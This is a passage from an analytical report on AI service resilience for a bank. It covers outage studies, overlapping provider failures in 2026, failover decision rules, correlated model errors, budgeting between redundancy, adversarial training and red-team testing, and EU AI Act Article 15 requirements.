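
Training the cars on more dark junctions might have reduced the number of requests, provided that they also crossed safely without confirmation. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the company would update its software to handle such outages better. The update similarly aims to help the cars cross more decisively, by giving them information about regional power cuts. A car that hesitates less could also make more mistakes, and Waymo has published no test results for the change.

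The useful backups would have been extra capacity to answer requests and an independent source of information about the outage, such as a feed from the electricity company. More cameras would not have helped, because they would all have shown the same dark lights. Waymo has not said how many requests the cars made, how long the cars waited or how many blocked a junction, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra capacity or the independent source would have prevented more delay.

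## Service outages and whether backups fail together

When a host stops altogether, the bank notices at once, and what matters then is whether its backup is still running.

Supporters of redundancy expect that a backup will usually be available when the original fails, because most failures are local, such as a broken machine, a bad update or a power cut in one building. Sceptics reply that AI providers rent computers from one another and would take on one another's customers in an emergency, so a backup is least reliable when the bank needs it most. Both sides accept that a backup helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the original. If a tenth of the downtime has common causes, as in the earlier calculation, a second provider cuts downtime 10-fold instead of 200-fold. The two sides disagree about how large that share is, and there is little public evidence.

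### Incidents inside one provider

The most detailed records come from Microsoft. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models and other AI for customers.

| Where the incident began | Incidents | Share | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the model | 94 | 60% | Requests timing out, memory or processors running out |
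| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Faulty deployment settings, broken machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong labels on requests |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems while releasing changes |

Only a fifth of the incidents began in the infrastructure, the kind of failure people usually have in mind when they buy a spare host. Timeouts and exhausted resources in the software account for about two in five of all 156 incidents. A spare adds capacity in those cases, but it could also time out if it runs the same software at the same load.

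Of the incidents, 150 (96%) affected only one endpoint, an address where customers reach a deployed model. Ranganathan and colleagues take this as a sign that the platform contains its failures well. It also suggests that a bank with a second endpoint at the same provider could usually have switched to it.

The figure counts incidents from the provider's side, though, and a customer would see a different proportion. That proportion depends on how many endpoints each of the other six incidents hit, which the study doesn't give. If each hit 25 endpoints, the six would have caused 150 endpoint failures, as many as the 150 isolated incidents did, and half of the failures at a typical endpoint would be shared with 24 other endpoints. If each hit only two, the shared portion would be 7%.

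It also covers only incidents that Microsoft graded 2 or 2.5, on a scale where 0 is the most critical. It would therefore exclude any incident graded 0 or 1, and those are the most likely to take down many endpoints at once.

### How engineers ended the incidents

Of the 156 incidents Ranganathan and colleagues counted, rerouting traffic ended 7, restarts 14 and extra capacity 15, or 23% in all. That is a more modest share than they imply in their summary, where they say engineers eased many incidents by rerouting traffic, moving work to healthy machines or adding capacity. Engineers changed code or settings in 44 cases and deleted a deployment in one. In the remaining 75, nearly half of the total, they watched and took no other action.

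Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found even less rerouting in an earlier study of Microsoft's AI services, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They studied incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and examined the most severe ones by hand. Moving traffic to a healthy component resolved 2.7% of them.

| | Incidents to February 2024 | Incidents from April to June 2025 |
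|---|---|---|
| Began in infrastructure | 27.2% | 20% |
| Ended by moving traffic elsewhere | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Ended by adding capacity | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Ended without intervention | 19.7% | 48% |
| Missed by automatic monitoring | 38.3% | 26% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Chen and colleagues included services for customizing models as well as running them, their detection figure covers incidents of every severity, and the two teams defined their categories differently. But in both periods, switching to a spare ended fewer than one in twenty severe incidents.

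The records can't show that spares rarely help, because when a failover works automatically and customers notice nothing, there may be no severe incident to record. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's automated tools deal with some problems before they reach customers, so the study includes only the incidents that were left.

In some incidents without failover, healthy capacity may also have been available but the router did not send requests to it. Customers received a general server error in 74% of the 2025 incidents, and Ranganathan and colleagues think this points to gaps in monitoring that let the platform keep sending requests to software that could not answer them.

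Chen and colleagues found that configuration problems caused 24.5% of severe incidents, code bugs 21.5% and operators' mistakes 12.7%. Together these account for nearly three fifths of the total, and a backup that receives the same settings and code on the same day could share many of these faults. In one case, engineers set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed during maintenance. A second data centre run by the same engineers might have had the same shortage, but a second provider would not have.

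Another 14.1% came from how customers used the service. For example, one customer's badly built queries overloaded the processors. A bank that makes this kind of mistake will repeat it with its second provider.

Neither study can show how often two providers fail together, because both cover only Microsoft's incidents. Both also have Microsoft employees among their authors, and the company does not release the raw records, so outsiders cannot check the counts.

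### The morning of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services had trouble within hours of one another. The times below are Pacific Time.

| Service | Errors began | Service recovered | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | About 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
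| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | About 7:43 | 9:55 | A routing error |

Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", without naming the partners. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and Anthropic's errors began within minutes of Grok's.

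Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and others, so it may have moved the work elsewhere, or the two failures may have been unrelated. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok suffer overlapping service outages*, Anthropic's spokesperson did not identify an outside supplier. The two outages probably had a shared cause, but this is unconfirmed.

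The case for including OpenAI is much weaker. Its trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the company fixed the routing error at around 8:17, before its status page recorded another period of errors. ITPro reports that this period ended at 9:15, while Engadget reports 9:55. The later time fits the log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), if the log's times are in UTC. According to Xinhua, a common cause for all three outages had not been publicly confirmed.

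The evidence doesn't support the most obvious common causes. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, told ITPro that its services were working normally. Some users complained about Google's Gemini, but eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* says Google had not confirmed a widespread failure.

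Some people on X speculated that users locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI (2026) explains in an incident write-up that a change to its routing on 14 July sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, which then failed for about 40 minutes. This doesn't rule out the conjecture, because a surge of new users would make such a routing error worse. OpenAI could easily test the idea by publishing the number of requests it received each minute between 6:20 and 7:43 that morning, next to the numbers for the previous Thursday.

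### What a second provider would have done that day

If the bank used Claude to read customers' messages about disputed payments and had no backup, it would have had errors for 2 hours and 53 minutes.

A Grok backup would have helped for about seven minutes. ChatGPT would have covered the first 80 minutes, after which both services had problems for up to 93 minutes. "Elevated errors" means that only some requests fail, so software that tried each service in turn would have got some messages through even while both had problems. But the bank would still have needed a queue or human staff for part of the morning, whichever pair it had chosen.

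The 93 minutes on 3 September when Claude and ChatGPT were both down are weak evidence that the two companies' outages are linked. The earlier calculation assumed that each service is down 0.5% of the time, which gives 13 minutes of chance overlap a year, so 93 minutes is about seven years' worth. But this result depends heavily on the 0.5%. OpenAI's write-ups describe three incidents in July 2026 that lasted 8.3 hours in total, or 1.1% of the month. If both services were down at that rate and failed independently, they would overlap for about 66 minutes a year, and 93 minutes would be about 17 months' worth. Chance overlaps are also unevenly spread, with none for a year or two and then a long one in a single morning.

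Claude and Grok are different models from competing companies, so a bank that checked only the names on its contracts would have considered them independent. Reports of Anthropic's lease appeared in May, so even a bank that had investigated properly in March could still have been wrong by September.

In ITPro's article, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised companies to use several models and keep fallback procedures. But he also said that they cannot judge how concentrated their dependencies are while providers leave the causes of overlapping failures unclear. Buying a second model is still sensible on that evidence, but the evidence does not justify assuming that it at least halves the risk.

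### Shared parts within a provider

OpenAI's other incidents that summer show which parts its services share. On 2 June, according to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the interface that other companies' software uses all had errors during the same two hours or so. ChatGPT users could not log in. If a bank had planned for staff to paste messages into ChatGPT when its connection to the interface failed, both its main system and its backup would have been disrupted at once.

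On 19 July, maintenance by a cloud supplier took down one region's copy of a database that OpenAI's identity service relied on. The redundancy worked, though a little slowly. Engineers moved traffic away from the region, and service began to recover 38 minutes after the errors started (OpenAI, 2026).

The failure on 23 July lasted longer, from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. OpenAI (2026) traces it to network maintenance that went wrong at an infrastructure supplier and disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service had started to recover at 11:16 when the supplier's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic cut connections again. A bank that moved all its work back to OpenAI as soon as service improved could have suffered the second failure too.

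In these cases, the component that fails is often one in front of the backups, such as a router, a login service or a safeguard, so adding more copies of the model behind it would not have helped.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures two months later had little connection to AI companies but is very relevant to backups. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists the organisations affected between 12 and 17 November.

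| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams, the Copilot assistant and other services, for nearly 24 hours | A bug introduced in July on network gateway servers |
| 13 November | Workday | Software at more than 10,000 companies | An unintended link between its disaster-recovery systems and its live databases |
| 13 November | US Federal Aviation Administration | Air traffic control communications; airlines cancelled 12,462 flights | Overloaded routers |
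| 16 November | United Airlines | Data that pilots need before take-off | A companywide outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Logins and money transfers, for much of the day | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | An internal update |

The first two are the most relevant to whether backups fail together. Microsoft runs its services region by region and had safeguards to contain a problem within one region, but they failed and the bug spread around the world. The same faulty software had been on the gateways for about four months, so the regions shared the fault even though they were in separate buildings.

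Workday's case counts more heavily against redundancy because the recovery system was involved in the failure. A backup has to connect to the live system to copy its data, and damage can spread through that connection in either direction. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the backup read-only access to the live records and by keeping an older copy completely disconnected.

Chase's outage shows that a bank cannot avoid disruption by keeping everything in house. The outage also affected customers of other banks who were sending money to or from Chase accounts, and no backup at those banks could have completed the transfers.

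Kerravala says that none of the six failures was a cyberattack and that they were apparently unrelated. If so, the week is also a reason for caution about inferring a common cause for what happened on 3 September. People would have suspected a common cause if six AI providers had had large failures in six days. Kerravala concludes that organisations should plan for the loss of an entire service, not just a server or a data centre. The list supports that, but he picked the cases because they were conspicuous, and failovers that work get little coverage.

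### Deciding when to switch

A working backup helps only if someone orders the switch. Managers understandably hesitate, because the provider may be about to fix the problem and switching can lose records or confuse customers. The Microsoft figures give some support to waiting, since nearly half of the severe incidents in 2025 ended without any action beyond monitoring. But they also show that waiting can turn out badly. Ranganathan and colleagues report that a quarter of the incidents in April took longer than about 32 hours to resolve, and a quarter of those in May took longer than about 49 hours.

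The bank can set a rule for when to switch without guessing how long an outage will last. Suppose it loses £8,000 an hour without a host, as before, and that moving to the spare costs £4,000 in staff time and mishandled payments. It should wait 30 minutes, until the outage has cost as much as the move would, and then switch.

If the host comes back within 30 minutes, the bank pays only for the time it waited and was right not to switch. If the outage lasts longer, the bank pays £4,000 for waiting and another £4,000 for switching, when switching at once would have cost only £4,000. The rule therefore never costs more than twice what the bank would have paid with perfect foresight. If a manager kept waiting through an outage as long as OpenAI's on 23 July, the bank would lose about £54,000.

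The bank could improve on this rule if it knew how long its provider's outages usually last. If most outages that reach five minutes go on for hours, it should switch after five minutes. Either way, it needs to write the rule down beforehand and name the person who can act on it, because finding someone with the authority can easily take half an hour.

A bank should not wait for its provider to announce a failure, because by sending its own test payments it will sometimes know about the failure before the provider does. People rather than monitoring systems reported 38.3% of the AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services.

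### When the backup gives the same wrong answer

Backups can also fail together while every host is running. Chen and colleagues found that 14.5% of severe incidents involved invalid output, meaning that the model returned an answer without an error but the answer was poor, or a filter blocked the wrong text. Faulty processors, for instance, can make a model produce gibberish. A second provider is a good defence against such faults, because its processors are unlikely to break in the same way at the same time, and comparing the two answers would reveal the problem.

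A backup model protects less well against mistakes caused by the question itself. Suppose the bank asks two models whether to approve each of 1,000 disputed refunds, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 of them.

Now suppose that 900 of the cases are easy and each model gets 2% of them wrong, while 100 are hard and each model gets 82% wrong. Each model's overall error rate is still 10%. We would expect both models to be wrong on fewer than one of the easy cases and about 67 of the hard ones. The total is about 68, nearly seven times the result of the simple calculation, even though neither model influences the other and their errors are unrelated within each group.

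In general, if *p* is the chance that a model gets a particular case wrong, and the two models find the same cases difficult, then:

share of cases both get wrong = (average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. If every case were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the errors would be independent. Here the first term is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0576, so uneven difficulty accounts for most of the shared errors.

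This weakens the alarm suggested earlier, which goes off when two models disagree. A refund request has only two possible answers, so when both models are wrong they agree, and the alarm doesn't go off. In the example, comparing the models would catch about 32 of the first model's 100 mistakes, instead of the 90 it would catch if their errors were independent.

Two models may also have learned the same falsehood, perhaps from the same web pages, which would raise the number of joint errors above 68. The bank can separate this effect from that of difficulty by grouping past cases by difficulty, for example by how often its own investigators disagreed about them, and counting the joint errors in each group. If both models are wrong on about 67 of the 100 hard cases, difficulty explains the joint errors, and the bank should send such cases to people. If the figure is closer to 80, the models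 share another source of error, and replacing one of them with a model trained on different data could help.

### How to find out whether providers are independent

Collecting outage data on many pairs of providers at once could shorten the time needed to tell whether they fail together. An independent group could send the same small request, with a known correct answer, to five providers every minute and publish the results. Five providers make ten pairs. If each provider is down 0.5% of the time and they fail independently, the ten pairs should have about 2 hours of joint downtime a year between them. If the two providers in each pair instead share a tenth of their downtime, the total should be about 46 hours. That difference is large enough to detect with a few years of records, even if a single outage affects several pairs.

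Timing alone would not show why two providers failed together. Providers would also need to state in each incident report which site failed and who owned it. SpaceXAI named Memphis as the site within hours but did not name the affected partners, and Anthropic did not say where its infrastructure had failed. UK regulators could compare such reports confidentially if the rules for critical third parties covered AI developers and the data centres they rent.

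Until then, a bank can ask each provider where its model runs, which networks and login services it depends on, and how much spare capacity it would have if a competitor failed. It should also ask to be told when any of this changes. A provider that refuses to answer may still be independent of the bank's other provider, but the bank should not count on it.

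## Choosing and combining the methods on a limited budget

A bank that knows where its providers run their models still has to decide what to buy. Supporters of redundancy would start with a spare host, because every host fails sooner or later. Supporters of adversarial training would start with the fraud model, because thieves try to fool it every day. Supporters of stress testing would first measure how much each kind of shock costs the bank, because they think either choice is a guess without that information.

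Each group could be right about a different bank, and an invented budget shows which facts decide the matter.

### One year's budget

Suppose the bank loses £200,000 in an average year to attacks on its fraud model, £120,000 to data outages and £300,000 to hosting outages. It can spend £120,000 a year on prevention. A spare host and a second device feed would together cost £100,000. Hardening the model against disguised payments would also cost £100,000, so the bank can afford only one of these options, with £20,000 left for tests.

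We assume that redundancy removes 90% of the hosting losses and half of the data losses, and that adversarial training removes 60% of the attack losses.

| Cause of loss | Yearly loss | Saved by redundancy | Saved by adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | £200,000 | – | £120,000 |
| Data outages | £120,000 | £60,000 | – |
| Hosting outages | £300,000 | £270,000 | – |
| Total | £620,000 | £330,000 | £120,000 |

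Redundancy is the better buy, saving £230,000 after its price, compared with £20,000 for adversarial training. If attacks cost five times as much, adversarial training saves £600,000 before its price, while redundancy still saves £330,000. Adversarial training becomes the better buy once attack losses exceed £550,000 a year.

Both percentages may also be too high. Thieves adapt, so suppose that half of the attack losses soon come from disguises the training does not cover. The 90% figure for hosting assumes that about a tenth of the downtime comes from causes that both hosts share. If half of it does, redundancy removes only about 50% of the hosting losses. The table adds these changes one at a time.

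| Assumptions | Saved by redundancy | Saved by adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| As first estimated | £330,000 | £120,000 |
| Attacks cost five times as much | £330,000 | £600,000 |
| Half of those losses also come from new disguises | £330,000 | £300,000 |
| Half of hosting downtime also has shared causes | £210,000 | £300,000 |

Each change makes the other method the better choice. Small errors matter too, because a one-point loss of accuracy costs this bank £876,000 a year. Even when attacks cost £1 million, a hardened model would no longer be a better choice than redundancy if it were 0.4 points less accurate on ordinary payments.

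The bank's records will probably make redundancy look more valuable than it is. They show hosting outages in full but may omit silent failures, and the bank may record a cleverly disguised theft as ordinary fraud. Before it compares savings, the bank should review a sample of past frauds and check what data the model had when it missed them.

### What a test is worth

A stress test saves nothing by itself in this budget. It pays when it corrects an assumption and the bank then buys something different.

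Suppose attacks cost £1 million a year, and the bank thinks hardening is equally likely to cut that by 60% or, if thieves adapt quickly, by only 10%. Hardening would save £350,000 on average, slightly more than the £330,000 from redundancy, so the bank would choose it without further evidence. If a red team first attacked a trial version and found out which figure was right, the bank could harden the model if it was 60% and buy the spares if it was 10%. This would raise the average saving to £465,000, so the test is worth up to £115,000.

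Real testers sometimes miss weaknesses. If this red team overlooked half of the weak models it attacked, the test would be worth about £57,500, still far more than the £20,000 set aside for testing.

If attacks cost £200,000, even perfect hardening would save less than redundancy, so the same red-team test could not change the bank's choice. The bank would learn more by testing whether its two hosts share a login service.

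A test can also reveal a cheaper fix. In the earlier example, cutting the device feed for 1% of payments cost about £30 and showed that no alarm sounded when the feed was lost. If engineers can repair most data outages quickly once they notice them, an alarm might remove 90% of the £120,000 loss. Adding a second feed could then save at most £12,000, compared with £60,000 without the alarm.

### How the methods interfere

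A backup can weaken a hardened service. Suppose the bank hardens its main model but keeps an older, unhardened one on the spare host. Thieves can then flood the main host with requests until the bank switches to the weaker model. In the earlier example, a hardened model caught 60% of disguised fraud and an ordinary one caught 30%. At those rates, 1,000 disguised payments of £200 would bring the thieves £80,000 if the main model checked them and £140,000 if the backup did.

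That argument is based on how failover works, not on a recorded attack. The nearest support comes from Tukur and colleagues, who argue that weak protection against accidents can expose a system to attackers, and that a break-in can make the system behave unsafely. They also say researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, so failover trials may well leave out attacks.

Using the weaker backup is still better than approving every payment, which would let thieves take £200,000, but it allows more theft than refusing all payments until the main host returns. The bank could instead run a copy of the hardened model on the spare host, but the copy would miss the same attacks as the original. Hardening a second, different model avoids both problems but roughly doubles the training cost.

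If the bank rents its language models, it may be unable to harden either one. After a major outage of Anthropic's Claude on 2 June 2026, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) warned that a backup model may give different results, so a firm needs a set of tests for every model it might switch to. It suggests avoiding this problem by finding another host for the same model. That would have helped if Anthropic's own systems were at fault, but not if the model itself had started giving bad answers.

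The number of cases to test grows quickly as the bank adds models and hosts. The fraud model has four data feeds, so if at most one fails at a time, the bank has to test five cases, one with every feed working and one for each feed failing. Testing two models on each of two hosts raises the total to 20, and the bank has to repeat the affected cases whenever it retrains a model.

Each added provider also gives intruders another way in. Suppose each host has a 1% chance a year of a break-in that exposes customer records and costs the bank £5 million. A second host holding the same records raises the expected annual loss from £50,000 to almost £100,000, which reduces the saving from redundancy by about £50,000. The probabilities are invented, but a second host increases the risk because a thief needs to break into only one, just as the service needs only one working host to keep running. Giving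 the spare host fewer records would reduce the danger, but the model needs recent spending history to score payments properly.

Workday's outage in November 2026 is better evidence that recovery equipment can damage the service it protects. Tests on a live system carry a similar risk. Suppose the bank practises its failover four times a year, the switch fails one time in ten, and each failure leaves payments unscreened for half an hour. The drills would cost about £1,600 a year in extra fraud, and less once engineers had fixed the faults found in early drills. Without drills, the same failure rate would reduce the annual saving from the spare host by £27,000. So the drills are worth running on average, but on rare occasions one could corrupt both copies of the customer records. A drill at three in the morning is safer, but it may miss faults that appear only under full load.

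### How the methods help one another

Red-team tests produce examples for adversarial training, and OpenAI has shown with its browser agent that this is practical. The bank should keep some of these attacks out of training. If its red team finds 500 disguised payments that get past the model, the developers could train on 400 and test on the other 100. Ideally, those 100 would use a kind of disguise missing from the 400. If the test payments are too similar to the training ones, a good result may show only that the model remembers the examples.

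A test is also the only convincing proof that a failover works, and it has to check the backup's answers as well as the connection. In Pandey and Singh's simulation, one backup model never answered correctly, and a bank that only counted replies would have passed it.

The spare host also makes testing on the live service much less dangerous, because the testers can break one host while the other serves customers. The bank can also run a newly hardened model on the spare for a week, feed it copies of real payments, and compare its scores with those of the current model. This lets the bank find out whether the new model refuses too many honest customers before it decides on any real payments.

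Training for missing inputs can also replace some redundancy. If the device data feed fails, a spare model that works without that data can partly make up for not having a second feed.

Some of these gains depend on the order in which the methods are bought. A bank that hardens its model before testing it has to guess which disguises to train on. If it runs a small test first, it can spend the same money training on disguises that got past the model.

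### What firms do in practice

Published advice is a poor guide to how firms divide their money between the three methods. Thoughtworks says that many companies take far less care over the resilience of generative AI than over that of a database or cloud provider, but it offers no figures. It first recommends simple fallbacks, less dependence on AI coding tools and better monitoring. It considers a second language model worthwhile only in some cases because of the added complexity. These priorities are a consultancy's judgement, and they broadly fit the budget example, in which the alarm was the best value for money.

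Of Tukur and colleagues' 34 guidelines, 26 are on security and 8 are on safety. These are researchers' recommendations, so the split is not evidence that firms spend more on stopping attackers than on surviving accidents.

A sound survey would ask firms when they last ran their service on a backup model, what share of their work the backup handled, and whether anyone had attacked it in a test. If it asked only whether they had a backup model, firms that had a contract for one but had never used it could say yes. The survey would also need to sample firms at random, because those that volunteer for a survey on resilience have probably thought about it more than most.

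### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act requires protection against both accidents and attacks, without ranking them. Under Article 15, in the European Commission's edition, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and technical redundancy may be a way to make them robust. They must also withstand outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, with measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

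Article 15 names neither adversarial training nor stress testing. A firm could presumably meet the duty on adversarial examples with filters and limits on what the model may do, if those suited the risk. Two other duties affect a firm that retrains its model. It must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so any accuracy lost through hardening should show up there. If the system keeps learning after release, the developers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next. A fraud model that learns mainly from payments it flagged itself would have this problem.

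*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that only high-risk systems have to meet Article 15. The bank's fraud model is probably exempt. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, which discusses the Commission's draft guidelines, the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A credit-scoring model at the same bank would be high-risk if the bank used it in the EU.

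The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

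The standards matter because a firm that follows them is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Firms therefore have no official measure of how much redundancy or hardening is enough. National guidance fills part of the gap. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, has separate sections on backup plans and on systems that continue to learn.

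A firm that builds a high-risk system on another company's model is responsible for meeting Article 15, but it may not get the technical information it needs to prove that it does. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, for which they worked with a bank on the design of a system that ranks job applicants using an outside language model. The design uses the model without further training, so the bank cannot use adversarial training and must rely on tests, backups and limits on the model's use. A backup from a second supplier would require the bank to collect the same evidence for a second model. Punzi and colleagues illustrate their checklist with a simplified example and leave measuring its effects to later work.

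The EU AI Act may discourage some improvements. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. If hardening a credit-scoring model or adding a different backup model counted as a significant change, a bank could stay outside Article 15 by leaving a weak system unchanged.
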